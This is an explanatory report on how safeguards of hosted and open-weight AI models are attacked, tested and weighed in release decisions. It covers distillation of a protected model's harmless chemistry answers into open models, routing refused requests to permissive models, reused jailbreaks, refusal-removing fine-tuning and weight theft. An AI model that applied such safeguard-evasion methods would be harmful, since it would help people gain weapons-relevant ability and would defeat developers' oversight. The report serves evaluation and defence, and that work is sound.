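Kaunismaa and colleagues tested whether someone could use a well-protected model to make an open model more dangerous without ever getting a harmful answer from the protected one. They started with versions of four open models designed never to refuse, which answered questions about chemical weapons, but not very well. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger closed model, harmless questions from a neighbouring area of chemistry and fine-tuned the open models on about 5,000 of its answers. They then tested the open models on eight chemical-weapons tasks.

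They measured the improvement as

share of the gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W),

where W is the open model's score before fine-tuning, F is its score afterwards, and S is the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. If the open model improved from 1 to 1.8 and Claude scored 3, for example, the share would be 40%.

Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion weights, recovered 38.8% of the gap, and a version of Llama with 8 billion weights recovered 24.7%. Fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks, or on answers the open model had written itself, helped only a little or made the results worse, so the improvement depended on the stronger model's answers.

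The same open model becomes more dangerous as hosted models improve. When the researchers used answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1% of the gap. They still measured the gap against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result doesn't mean Llama came close to Opus.

Filters gave limited protection. A demonstration system with Constitutional Classifiers refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions, and even refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. But the researchers found other harmless questions that it would answer. Training on those answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from a similar model without the filters. In a separate experiment, training on openly harmful material recovered 50.9% of the gap, and training on harmless material recovered 33.7%. Withholding all the harmful answers would therefore have reduced the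 improvement by only about a third.

These percentages describe the quality of written answers. Nobody carried out the procedures, and a single wrong solvent can ruin one, so a model that recovers 40% of the gap in scores won't necessarily produce 40% as many working procedures. A language model scored the answers. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it caught only about half of the serious mistakes that the researchers deliberately inserted.

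The subject of the harmless questions also mattered. Answers about more distant subjects, such as biology, recovered at most about 17% of the gap. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that distillation passes on dangerous abilities regardless of subject. Scale may explain the difference, since Kaunismaa and colleagues trained on thousands of answers and the alleged distillation campaigns collected millions. If the transfer does depend on subject, a provider could protect itself by restricting a few neighbouring subjects, which most customers wouldn't notice.

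### Dividing a task between models

An attacker can also combine models without training anything. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe earlier work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), who split a harmful task between two models. A stronger hosted model handled difficult parts that looked harmless, and a weaker model that rarely refused did the rest.

Anthropic found a commercial service for life scientists, some of them in military institutions. The service sent most requests to Claude and used a competitor's more permissive model for those that Claude would refuse. One customer's project involved making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

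Monitoring for high volume won't help much against either method. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only about one answer for every 30,000 exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign, and their exchanges would look like a chemistry student's. They suggest that providers verify customers before giving them advanced scientific help, and that developers of open models test, before release, how much someone could improve the model with a hosted model's answers. That test would need a margin for better hosted models that may be released later, because the developer can't withdraw the open model.

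### Stolen weights

When someone steals a model's weights, an online deployment immediately becomes an offline one. The thief can do anything that is possible with a downloaded model, and can also practise attacks on the stolen copy before using them against the hosted service. These attacks should transfer far better than attacks developed on an unrelated open model, because the stolen and hosted models have identical weights.

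*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
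| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The fifth security level (SL5) is still mostly a goal, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard meant to turn it into specific requirements.

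It is hard to tell which level any developer meets. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker gives only a personal estimate of current practice, which is "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker also says that some weights are still on researchers' laptops, though developers will probably confine them to data centres. A developer that wants people to trust its hosted safeguards should say which level it meets and who verified this.

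As a made-up example, suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm a year without safeguards and 1 unit with hosted safeguards. A 2% chance that thieves obtain the weights and publish them would add about 2 units to the expected harm. Halving the harm that gets past the safeguards would then prevent about half a unit, while halving the chance of theft would prevent about one. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a government steals the weights and keeps them to itself, which would limit the number of users but not necessarily the harm.

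The developer might never find out that its weights were stolen because, according to SecurityWeek, a skilled attacker can copy them without altering the original file. But the file's size helps the developer. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so if the developer limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, copying it would take 200 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of that size would still need 50 days.

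A developer of a hosted model can also prepare for theft by using the safeguards designed for open models. For example, if it filters dangerous biology out of the training data, a stolen copy of the model won't have that knowledge. But a rival that obtains design knowledge instead of the weights could build a similar model with no safeguards. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on important design knowledge in a brief conversation.

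### What defenders gain from open models

Open models also help people protect hosted ones. A researcher outside the company can read an open model's activations and retrain it, which a hosted service rarely allows. The study of coded fine-tuning attacks developed its probe on Llama 3.1 70B, but the providers who could use such a probe run closed models. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed open models to measure how much harm could come from answers that a hosted filter classified as safe, and they told the developers before publishing.

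Much of this work doesn't require the most capable open models. Kaunismaa and colleagues used open models from 2024, all much weaker than today's best, to find a weakness in current safeguards. But a defence that works on a small or old model may fail on a large one, and some research needs models with newer abilities.

Hosted services can build filters from open models, as DeepSeek did with V3, but attackers can then practise on the public model. If the provider only lightly fine-tunes the model, an input that fools the public version has a good chance of fooling the filter too. The provider can reduce this risk by training the filter heavily on private examples, keeping its weights secret and adding a second filter with a different design.

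## Testing a safeguard in the setting where it will be used

A provider that builds a filter from an open model should let its testers practise on that model first, because real attackers can. The rest of the test should also match the setting. Testers of a hosted service need to attack it through its interface while the filters, account checks and bans are running. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers need to switch those safeguards off and try to change the weights.

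### Testing a hosted service

Testers should attack the whole service, not its parts, or they may miss faults like the programming error in Anthropic's first test.

Testers should also adapt when their first attempts fail. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including weapons, hacking and terrorism. They then tried three jailbreaks, which needed control over different parts of the model's input.

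| What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| The user's prompt and the system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both prompts and the start of the model's reply | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest of these was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new version. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. A provider can easily catch this kind of failure by saving every attack that has worked and running them all on each new version.

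The second and third jailbreaks work only if the interface gives customers that much control. A chat website usually doesn't, so a test of the website would miss them. A provider that offers a website and an API has to test both.

Testers should record the hours and attempts that each success took, and the hours spent by anyone who failed. Suppose five people attack a service. Three succeed, after 4, 9 and 20 hours, and two give up after 40 hours each. The successful testers took 11 hours on average, but the team spent 113 hours on three successes, or about 38 hours per success. The 11-hour average makes the service look weaker than it is. Still, if attackers can share a jailbreak, the provider should worry most about the one that took four hours to find.

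A test in which every attack fails can rule out a high success rate only if it includes enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that n attempts all fail, (1 − s)ⁿ, is 5% when s is about 3/n. So s could still plausibly be as high as 1% after 300 failures, or 0.1% after 3,000. These limits apply only to attempts like the ones the testers made, and a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

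The test should also account for bans. Struppek and colleagues give the time each attack took but don't report whether DeepSeek closed any accounts. If a service bans users, the test can count lost accounts as extra attack time, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

How quickly a provider fixes a jailbreak matters as much as how long attackers take to find the first one. Suppose a team working around the clock needs 10 hours to find a jailbreak, and the provider needs 72 hours to fix it. If the team starts searching again after every fix, it will have a working jailbreak 88% of the time (72/82). If the provider can fix each one in two hours, this falls to 17% (2/12). Both figures assume that every search takes 10 hours, although a good fix should make the next search harder.

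According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, testers from FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI mitigated the weakness before it deployed the model. After a repair like this, testers should attack the service again with the old attack, variations of it and some new ideas. AISI couldn't do this for the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Testers should also repeat the test when the service gets a new model, a new filter or a looser blocking threshold.

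### Testing weights before release

Before testing an open model, the developer should remove everything that a user could leave out, including filters and the system prompt. The testers then tamper with the weights within a stated budget, which should cover computing power, training data, skill and the number of settings they may try.

A claim that a model "resists tampering" means little without the attack budget used in the test. O'Brien and colleagues reported a budget of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on up to 305 million tokens. The budget should fit the attacker in the threat model. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals by fine-tuning models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, which a skilled individual could do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an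 attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing power.

Testers have to measure what the model can do as well as how often it refuses, because an attacker can remove refusals far more easily than add knowledge the model lacks.

Dombrowski and colleagues measure the two separately and multiply them:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose biology part O'Brien and colleagues used. To keep refusals from affecting this score, Dombrowski and colleagues treat as the model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as its first token, even if the model would have refused.

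The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The gap widened with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. This is probably because larger models have more dangerous knowledge, which becomes accessible when their refusals are removed.

### One model in three states

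This example uses invented scores for one model as a full hosted service, as bare, unaltered weights, and as weights after testers have used up their tampering budget. General ability is the score on a test of ordinary knowledge and reasoning.

| State | Compliance rate | Accuracy | Effective dangerous capability | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 80% |
| Bare weights | 20% | 60% | 12.0% | 80% |
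| Tampered weights | 95% | 64% | 60.8% | 78% |

The 1.2% supports the developer's claim that customers of its hosted service rarely get dangerous help, as long as the weights stay secret. A business that plans to install the model without filters should look at the 12.0%. To judge whether the weights are safe to publish, the developer has to use the 60.8%, not either of the lower figures.

The safety gap of the published model is 48.8 percentage points (60.8 − 12.0). For the hosted service it is 59.6 points, which is how much protection would disappear if someone stole and tampered with the weights.

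Most of the last score in the table comes from knowledge the model had before tampering. If tampering had removed refusals without teaching the model anything, the score would have been 57% (95% × 60%), so new knowledge added only 3.8 points. More refusal training would do little to make this model safer unless it also made the refusals much harder to remove. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep the knowledge out of the weights.

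A developer should publish the scores for all three states and not just the gap between them, because a small gap isn't necessarily a good result. A model has no gap if it scores 60% in every state because it had no safeguards to lose, or 5% in every state because it has very little relevant knowledge.

Guessing also inflates the scores. On a test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% right, so at 95% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 24%. A tester can correct for this by replacing accuracy with (accuracy − 25%) / 75%, which lowers an accuracy of 64% to 52%. Multiplying compliance by accuracy also assumes the model is as willing to answer the questions it understands as the ones it doesn't. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of none, and publishing one could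 be a security risk.

### The same attacks on 21 models

Safeguards are hard to compare when each developer picks its own attacks. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but *TamperBench* cites a finding by Casper and colleagues that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the defence's own developers.

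*TamperBench* applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most eight billion weights. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B that earlier researchers trained to resist tampering. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an honest business might. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs its internal calculations without changing the weights. An automated search tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model.

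StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scores the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are. The search keeps the highest StrongREJECT score among attacked models that lost no more than 10% of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search can produce models that comply with every request but are no longer very useful. In one case, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

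All 21 models failed, because at least one attack on each raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying within the limit. The most effective attack, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak, averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by choosing the simpler method. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more harmful.

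A separate experiment in *TamperBench* allows a rough comparison of defences, though the paper doesn't formally rank them. The researchers applied seven defences to each of three models with eight billion weights and attacked the resulting 21 versions. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attackers, did slightly better than the others. It lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the paper gives that comparison. With CTRL and T-Vaccine, scores were still at least 0.70, and the Llama models' MMLU-Pro results fell from 38–46% to 7–9%.

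TAR's small advantage may not be real protection. The version its developers published lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack it got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A model that gets more things wrong will probably also give less convincing harmful answers. The 10% limit doesn't catch this because it compares each attacked model with that model's score before the attack, which TAR had already lowered.

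*TamperBench* also shows how much a result depends on the attacker's budget. The researchers tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist a weak attack with at most 64 training steps and little harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuning lowered Booster's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 (lower is better). Against a full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models.

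The main tests cover only small models and defences based on refusal. In a preliminary test of two larger models (32 billion and 70 billion weights), harmful fine-tuning raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.93, so larger size doesn't seem to protect a model. Kuo and colleagues found that defences tested only against fine-tuning can also fail when someone makes other simple changes to the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

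Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI ran its own attack on the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the test was meant to determine whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

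Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with the skills and money to continue training gpt-oss, but not to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They trained both with OpenAI's own training software, which few attackers could match.

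The comparison model was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four tests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Training on hacking puzzles improved the model by less than the margin of error. None of the models broke into a simulated network without hints.

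One biology test shows why refusal and ability need to be measured separately. The released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, and anyone who saw only that score might have concluded that it lacked the ability to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

Repeated attempts could also make up for some of the model's weakness at hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. That many tries may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

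OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them. They may have overestimated the increase, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models they compared it with. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, which may have made their estimate too low. Their "worst case" is the worst that one well-equipped team achieved in 2025.

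METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight as implemented. One of them was to report refusals separately from lack of ability. The most important gap is that OpenAI didn't share its biology thresholds for the High level, though it told METR it had set them in advance. Outsiders can therefore check that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model came to the thresholds.

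METR's review was also less independent than an outside audit might be. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison with an earlier draft. METR also didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released its open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Because Inkling wasn't among the most capable models, the company mainly assessed marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models make possible. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of test: internal evaluations, attacks by outside testers, and a fine-tuning study to find the worst the model could do.

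The tests covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study. The company's own evaluations included harmful prompts in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. It also gave four organisations early access. FAR.AI tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

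Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) includes scores on two public safety tests. A higher score is better in every column here, including StrongREJECT, although in *TamperBench* a lower StrongREJECT score is better.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
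| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |

StrongREJECT is almost useless for choosing between these models. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Inkling's score, but Struppek and colleagues could jailbreak DeepSeek nearly every time. GLM-5.2 scored 98.5%, although it had refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. The adversarial prompts separate the models much better. The harmless prompts are a useful check on the adversarial scores, because Claude Fable 5 had an excellent adversarial score but did poorly on requests it should have answered.

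These scores describe the released model, so they can't support the decision to publish its weights. To inform that decision, the company made versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed and used them to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. This was the right test, but the model card gives only the overall conclusion, without scores for these versions. Readers can check more of the detail in OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models.

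The model card also reports that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly. The company recommends that businesses add input and output filters.

### Errors that make a safeguard look strong

Most bad tests err in the developer's favour, and a careful reader can often tell from the report what went wrong.

| Error | How it shows in the report |
|---|---|
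| The attacker was weak or fixed | Testers used direct requests or a standard list of jailbreaks, and nobody changed tactics after a failure |
| The budget was too small | The report gives no figures for training steps, data, cost or settings tried, or the harmful scores were still rising when the test ended |
| Refusals counted as lost ability | A low score on dangerous tasks appears without a refusal rate or a version that doesn't refuse |
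| Damaged general ability passed for safety | The report gives no general score from before the developer added the defence, or it shows a large drop |
| The developer tested the service but released the weights | Testers used a website or API, or filters were on during the test |

The second error can be hard to spot if a report includes only the final score. Suppose a defended model's harmful score is 10% after 100 steps of fine-tuning, 15% after 1,000 and 30% after 10,000. The developer could truthfully say that the score stayed at or below 30% for 10,000 steps, but nothing in the results suggests that it would stop rising. If the scores were 28%, 30% and 30%, more training of the same kind would probably raise the score little, though a different attack might still raise it further.

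A milder form of the last error is to test weights that differ slightly from the published ones. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss. They said its capabilities were similar to the final model's, but its scores weren't exactly comparable with those in the model card. Such a difference matters more when a developer changes the safety training between the test and the release.

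Some errors make a safeguard look weaker than it is. If the judge counts every compliant answer as harmful, a badly damaged model that agrees to help but writes nonsense will look dangerous. Limiting how much general ability the model can lose, as *TamperBench* does, helps to prevent this.

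## Choosing a release channel when weights cannot be recalled

After testers measure what a tampered model can do, its developer must still decide who gets the model and in what form. Tse and colleagues argue that developers are often choosing which release channel to use, not whether to release the model at all. The channels differ most in what the developer can do if it chooses wrongly.

| Channel | Who gets what | What the developer can do after a mistake |
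|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Chosen partners use the model on the developer's servers | End the partners' access |
| Hosted service | Anyone with an account can send requests | Add filters, restore an older version or close the service |
| Controlled download | Approved users get the weights | Stop new downloads and ask users to delete their copies |
| Free download | Anyone can get the weights | Take down its own copy |

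A developer gives up most of its control when it moves from a hosted service to a controlled download. It knows who received the weights, but any of those people can copy them, and a leaked copy can no more be recalled than an openly released one. If 200 approved users each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the file or having it stolen, the chance that it stays private is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A controlled download therefore suits a small group better than a large one.

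### What the choice depends on

If a model can't do anything dangerous even after tampering, its developer can publish it with little further analysis. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the release's marginal risk. Tse and colleagues consider this risk minimal if an open model only offers abilities that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They also note that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

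The estimate of added risk depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. Suppose that a new open model scores 50% on a test of dangerous ability after someone removes its refusals, and the best existing open model scores 45%. A hosted model would score 70% without its safeguards, but attackers who have to get past them manage only 2%. The best attackers can do today is the older open model's 45%, so the release adds five points. If there were no older open model, their best would be 2%, and the release would add 48 points. Comparing the new model with the hosted model's 70% would make it look harmless, even though attackers can't use that ability.

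Tse and colleagues base the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one far below them needs only a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but it could lead a developer to underestimate a model that trails the best closed models and is well ahead of every other open one.

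The developer also has to weigh the benefits of openness, some of which don't require a public download. A researcher could study a model's activations through vetted access, if the developer provides the tools. But a hospital that can't send patient records to anyone else needs the weights.

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but can't recall them once published, so waiting is valuable when it is unsure how dangerous the model is. Suppose a model will be useful for three years, open weights bring 10 units of benefit a year, and there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous enough to cause 100 units of harm a year. Publishing at once is worth 15 units on average (30 units of benefit minus 15 of expected harm).

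Suppose the developer instead hosts the model for six months, finds out whether it is dangerous, and publishes it only if it isn't. The developer gives up half a year of benefits but can expect about 24 units (0.95 × 25). Publishing at once is better only if the chance of danger is below about 1.8%. If six months of hosting reveals a danger only half the time, waiting is worth about 18 units, still more than publishing at once. These invented figures leave out any benefit or harm from the hosted service itself.

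### DeepSeek's three levels

According to its own earlier description of its models, DeepSeek used to release all their weights under the MIT License, which places few conditions on users. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation for V3.2, which DeepSeek released in December 2025, though the company may have run some privately.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it would withhold some weights. Guancha's (观察者网) *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, but gave no reason. Users had already saved copies. DeepSeek has announced these rules but may still revise them, and nobody has seen it apply them to a major release.

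DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. If it might publish a model, it tests that model without the safeguards of its hosted service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models.

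| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

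Guancha reports that DeepSeek took its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek acknowledged that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng 程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the policy. DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. For an L2 model, the company prioritizes safeguards that still work after release and considers releasing it in stages.

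A model's tendencies should count for little when the developer plans to publish its weights. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, because the provider controls any further training. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model to be inclined to deceive, much as they can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests.

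If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to Ifeng Tech's (凤凰网科技) *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability might not be enough, since most unlearning methods leave knowledge that fine-tuning can recover.

DeepSeek also judges its own compliance. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders may not be able to check how large it is. But the company promises that each model card will summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release. It also commissioned an assessment of a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from Concordia AI, which published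 it in November.

Chinese developers have usually not provided even a summary. Actualno cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of the models, or about 31.

### The levels applied to one model

Suppose that DeepSeek has a new model with the following scores, where a higher score means more dangerous ability. All the numbers are invented.

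| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 81 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek sets a level for each risk area, but it can't publish the weights for some areas and withhold them for others. The L3 rating for manipulation therefore determines how the whole model can be released. DeepSeek could offer the model through its website and API if its separate assessment of that channel allowed it. To publish the weights, it would have to show a sufficient safety margin for manipulation and also meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks.

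Testers might get different scores if they tampered with the model, and a fair comparison requires them to tamper with the strongest open model too. The press accounts describe tests without the hosted service's safeguards, but they don't mention fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raised the new model's score for chemical and biological risks from 50 to 58. The new model would seem to belong at L2 if testers compared that with the open model's original score of 55. If the same fine-tuning raised the open model's score to 62, the new model would stay at L1.

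A model's level can also fall without any change to the model. If a rival launched a hosted model that scored 90 for manipulation, DeepSeek's model would drop from L3 to L2. If another company then published an open model that scored 82, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, though it would be as good at manipulating people as before. Red-line analysis could catch this problem because it considers the harm itself and not the model's rank, but the press accounts list it only for L2 and L3.

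The lower level makes some sense, because once a more manipulative model is available to everyone, publishing a slightly weaker one adds little risk. But a company that follows this rule lets the least cautious developer of open models decide what counts as safe enough to publish.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues base their rule on how much risk remains, not on how a model ranks. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights with the usual documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further protection, so the developer can release the model in stages, give access to vetted researchers, restrict it to particular uses, or host it while deciding whether to release the weights. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and the developer suspends its release.

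The developer places a model in a zone by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four together, without a formula. A model that helps people find software flaws might be acceptable where organisations install security updates within days, but not where they take a year.

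Resilience is hard to factor into the release of weights as a free download, because they reach every country at once. A developer that assumed the resilience of its own country would underestimate the risk in less resilient ones. According to Guancha, DeepSeek's red-line analysis covers the setting, the source of the threat and the ability, and doesn't list resilience as a separate factor.

The two rules also differ on loss of control. DeepSeek tests for it, but Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that it belongs there. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

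DeepSeek's levels are easier to check, since anyone with the scores can work out the level. The zones reflect the actual harm more closely, but two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. A developer could use the levels to decide how much analysis a model needs and the zones to decide whether to publish it.

The yellow zone also works differently for open weights. A hosted provider can keep a yellow-zone model in use for years behind identity checks and filters, but an open-weight developer can rely on these only while it decides whether to publish. It then has to either reduce the risk with safeguards that stay in the weights or not publish the weights.

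### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, which helped write the zone framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could serve both attackers and defenders. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

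A staged release gives defenders a head start. Suppose the partners use the model to find flaws in common software, and every four weeks half of the computers still at risk get a security update. If the weights come out eight weeks later, 25% of the computers are still vulnerable, compared with about 71% if they come out after two weeks. The head start helps much less against harm that no update can prevent, such as sexual images of real people.

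The stages also let the developer reconsider before publishing the weights, but this only helps if it is willing to stop. Tse and colleagues don't say which results would have kept Z.ai from publishing. Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, so the stages evidently didn't produce safeguards that were hard to get around. Z.ai may have accepted this because it judged the remaining risk tolerable or expected people to remove the safeguards anyway. In either case, the stages only delayed when everyone got the model's abilities.

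### When a release goes wrong

OpenAI could reverse its faulty GPT-4o update in 2025 for every user at once, because it still had the only copy.

After the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in 2022, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The official download eventually disappeared, but the model still circulates widely, according to the publication Transformer.

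An old image generator can also stay dangerous for longer than an old text model. An old text model becomes less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can find and attackers move on to better models. But abusive images of children don't become less harmful over time, and a generator that could make realistic ones a few years ago still can.

After a bad open release, the developer depends on other people's help. Tse and colleagues see the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, as the natural place for identity checks and other limits on access. The platforms can also remove modified copies if they can recognise them. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model a modified copy came from, and to watermark the weights so that copies remain identifiable. People can defeat these methods with some effort, and they can re-upload a modified model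 without the original's restrictions on use.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can agree with the main platforms on how to report a dangerous version, keep examples of the model's output for investigators, and warn the people who would have to deal with any harm. These steps cannot recall the weights, so they should count for much less in the decision than a hosted provider's ability to shut a model down.

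### What EU law requires

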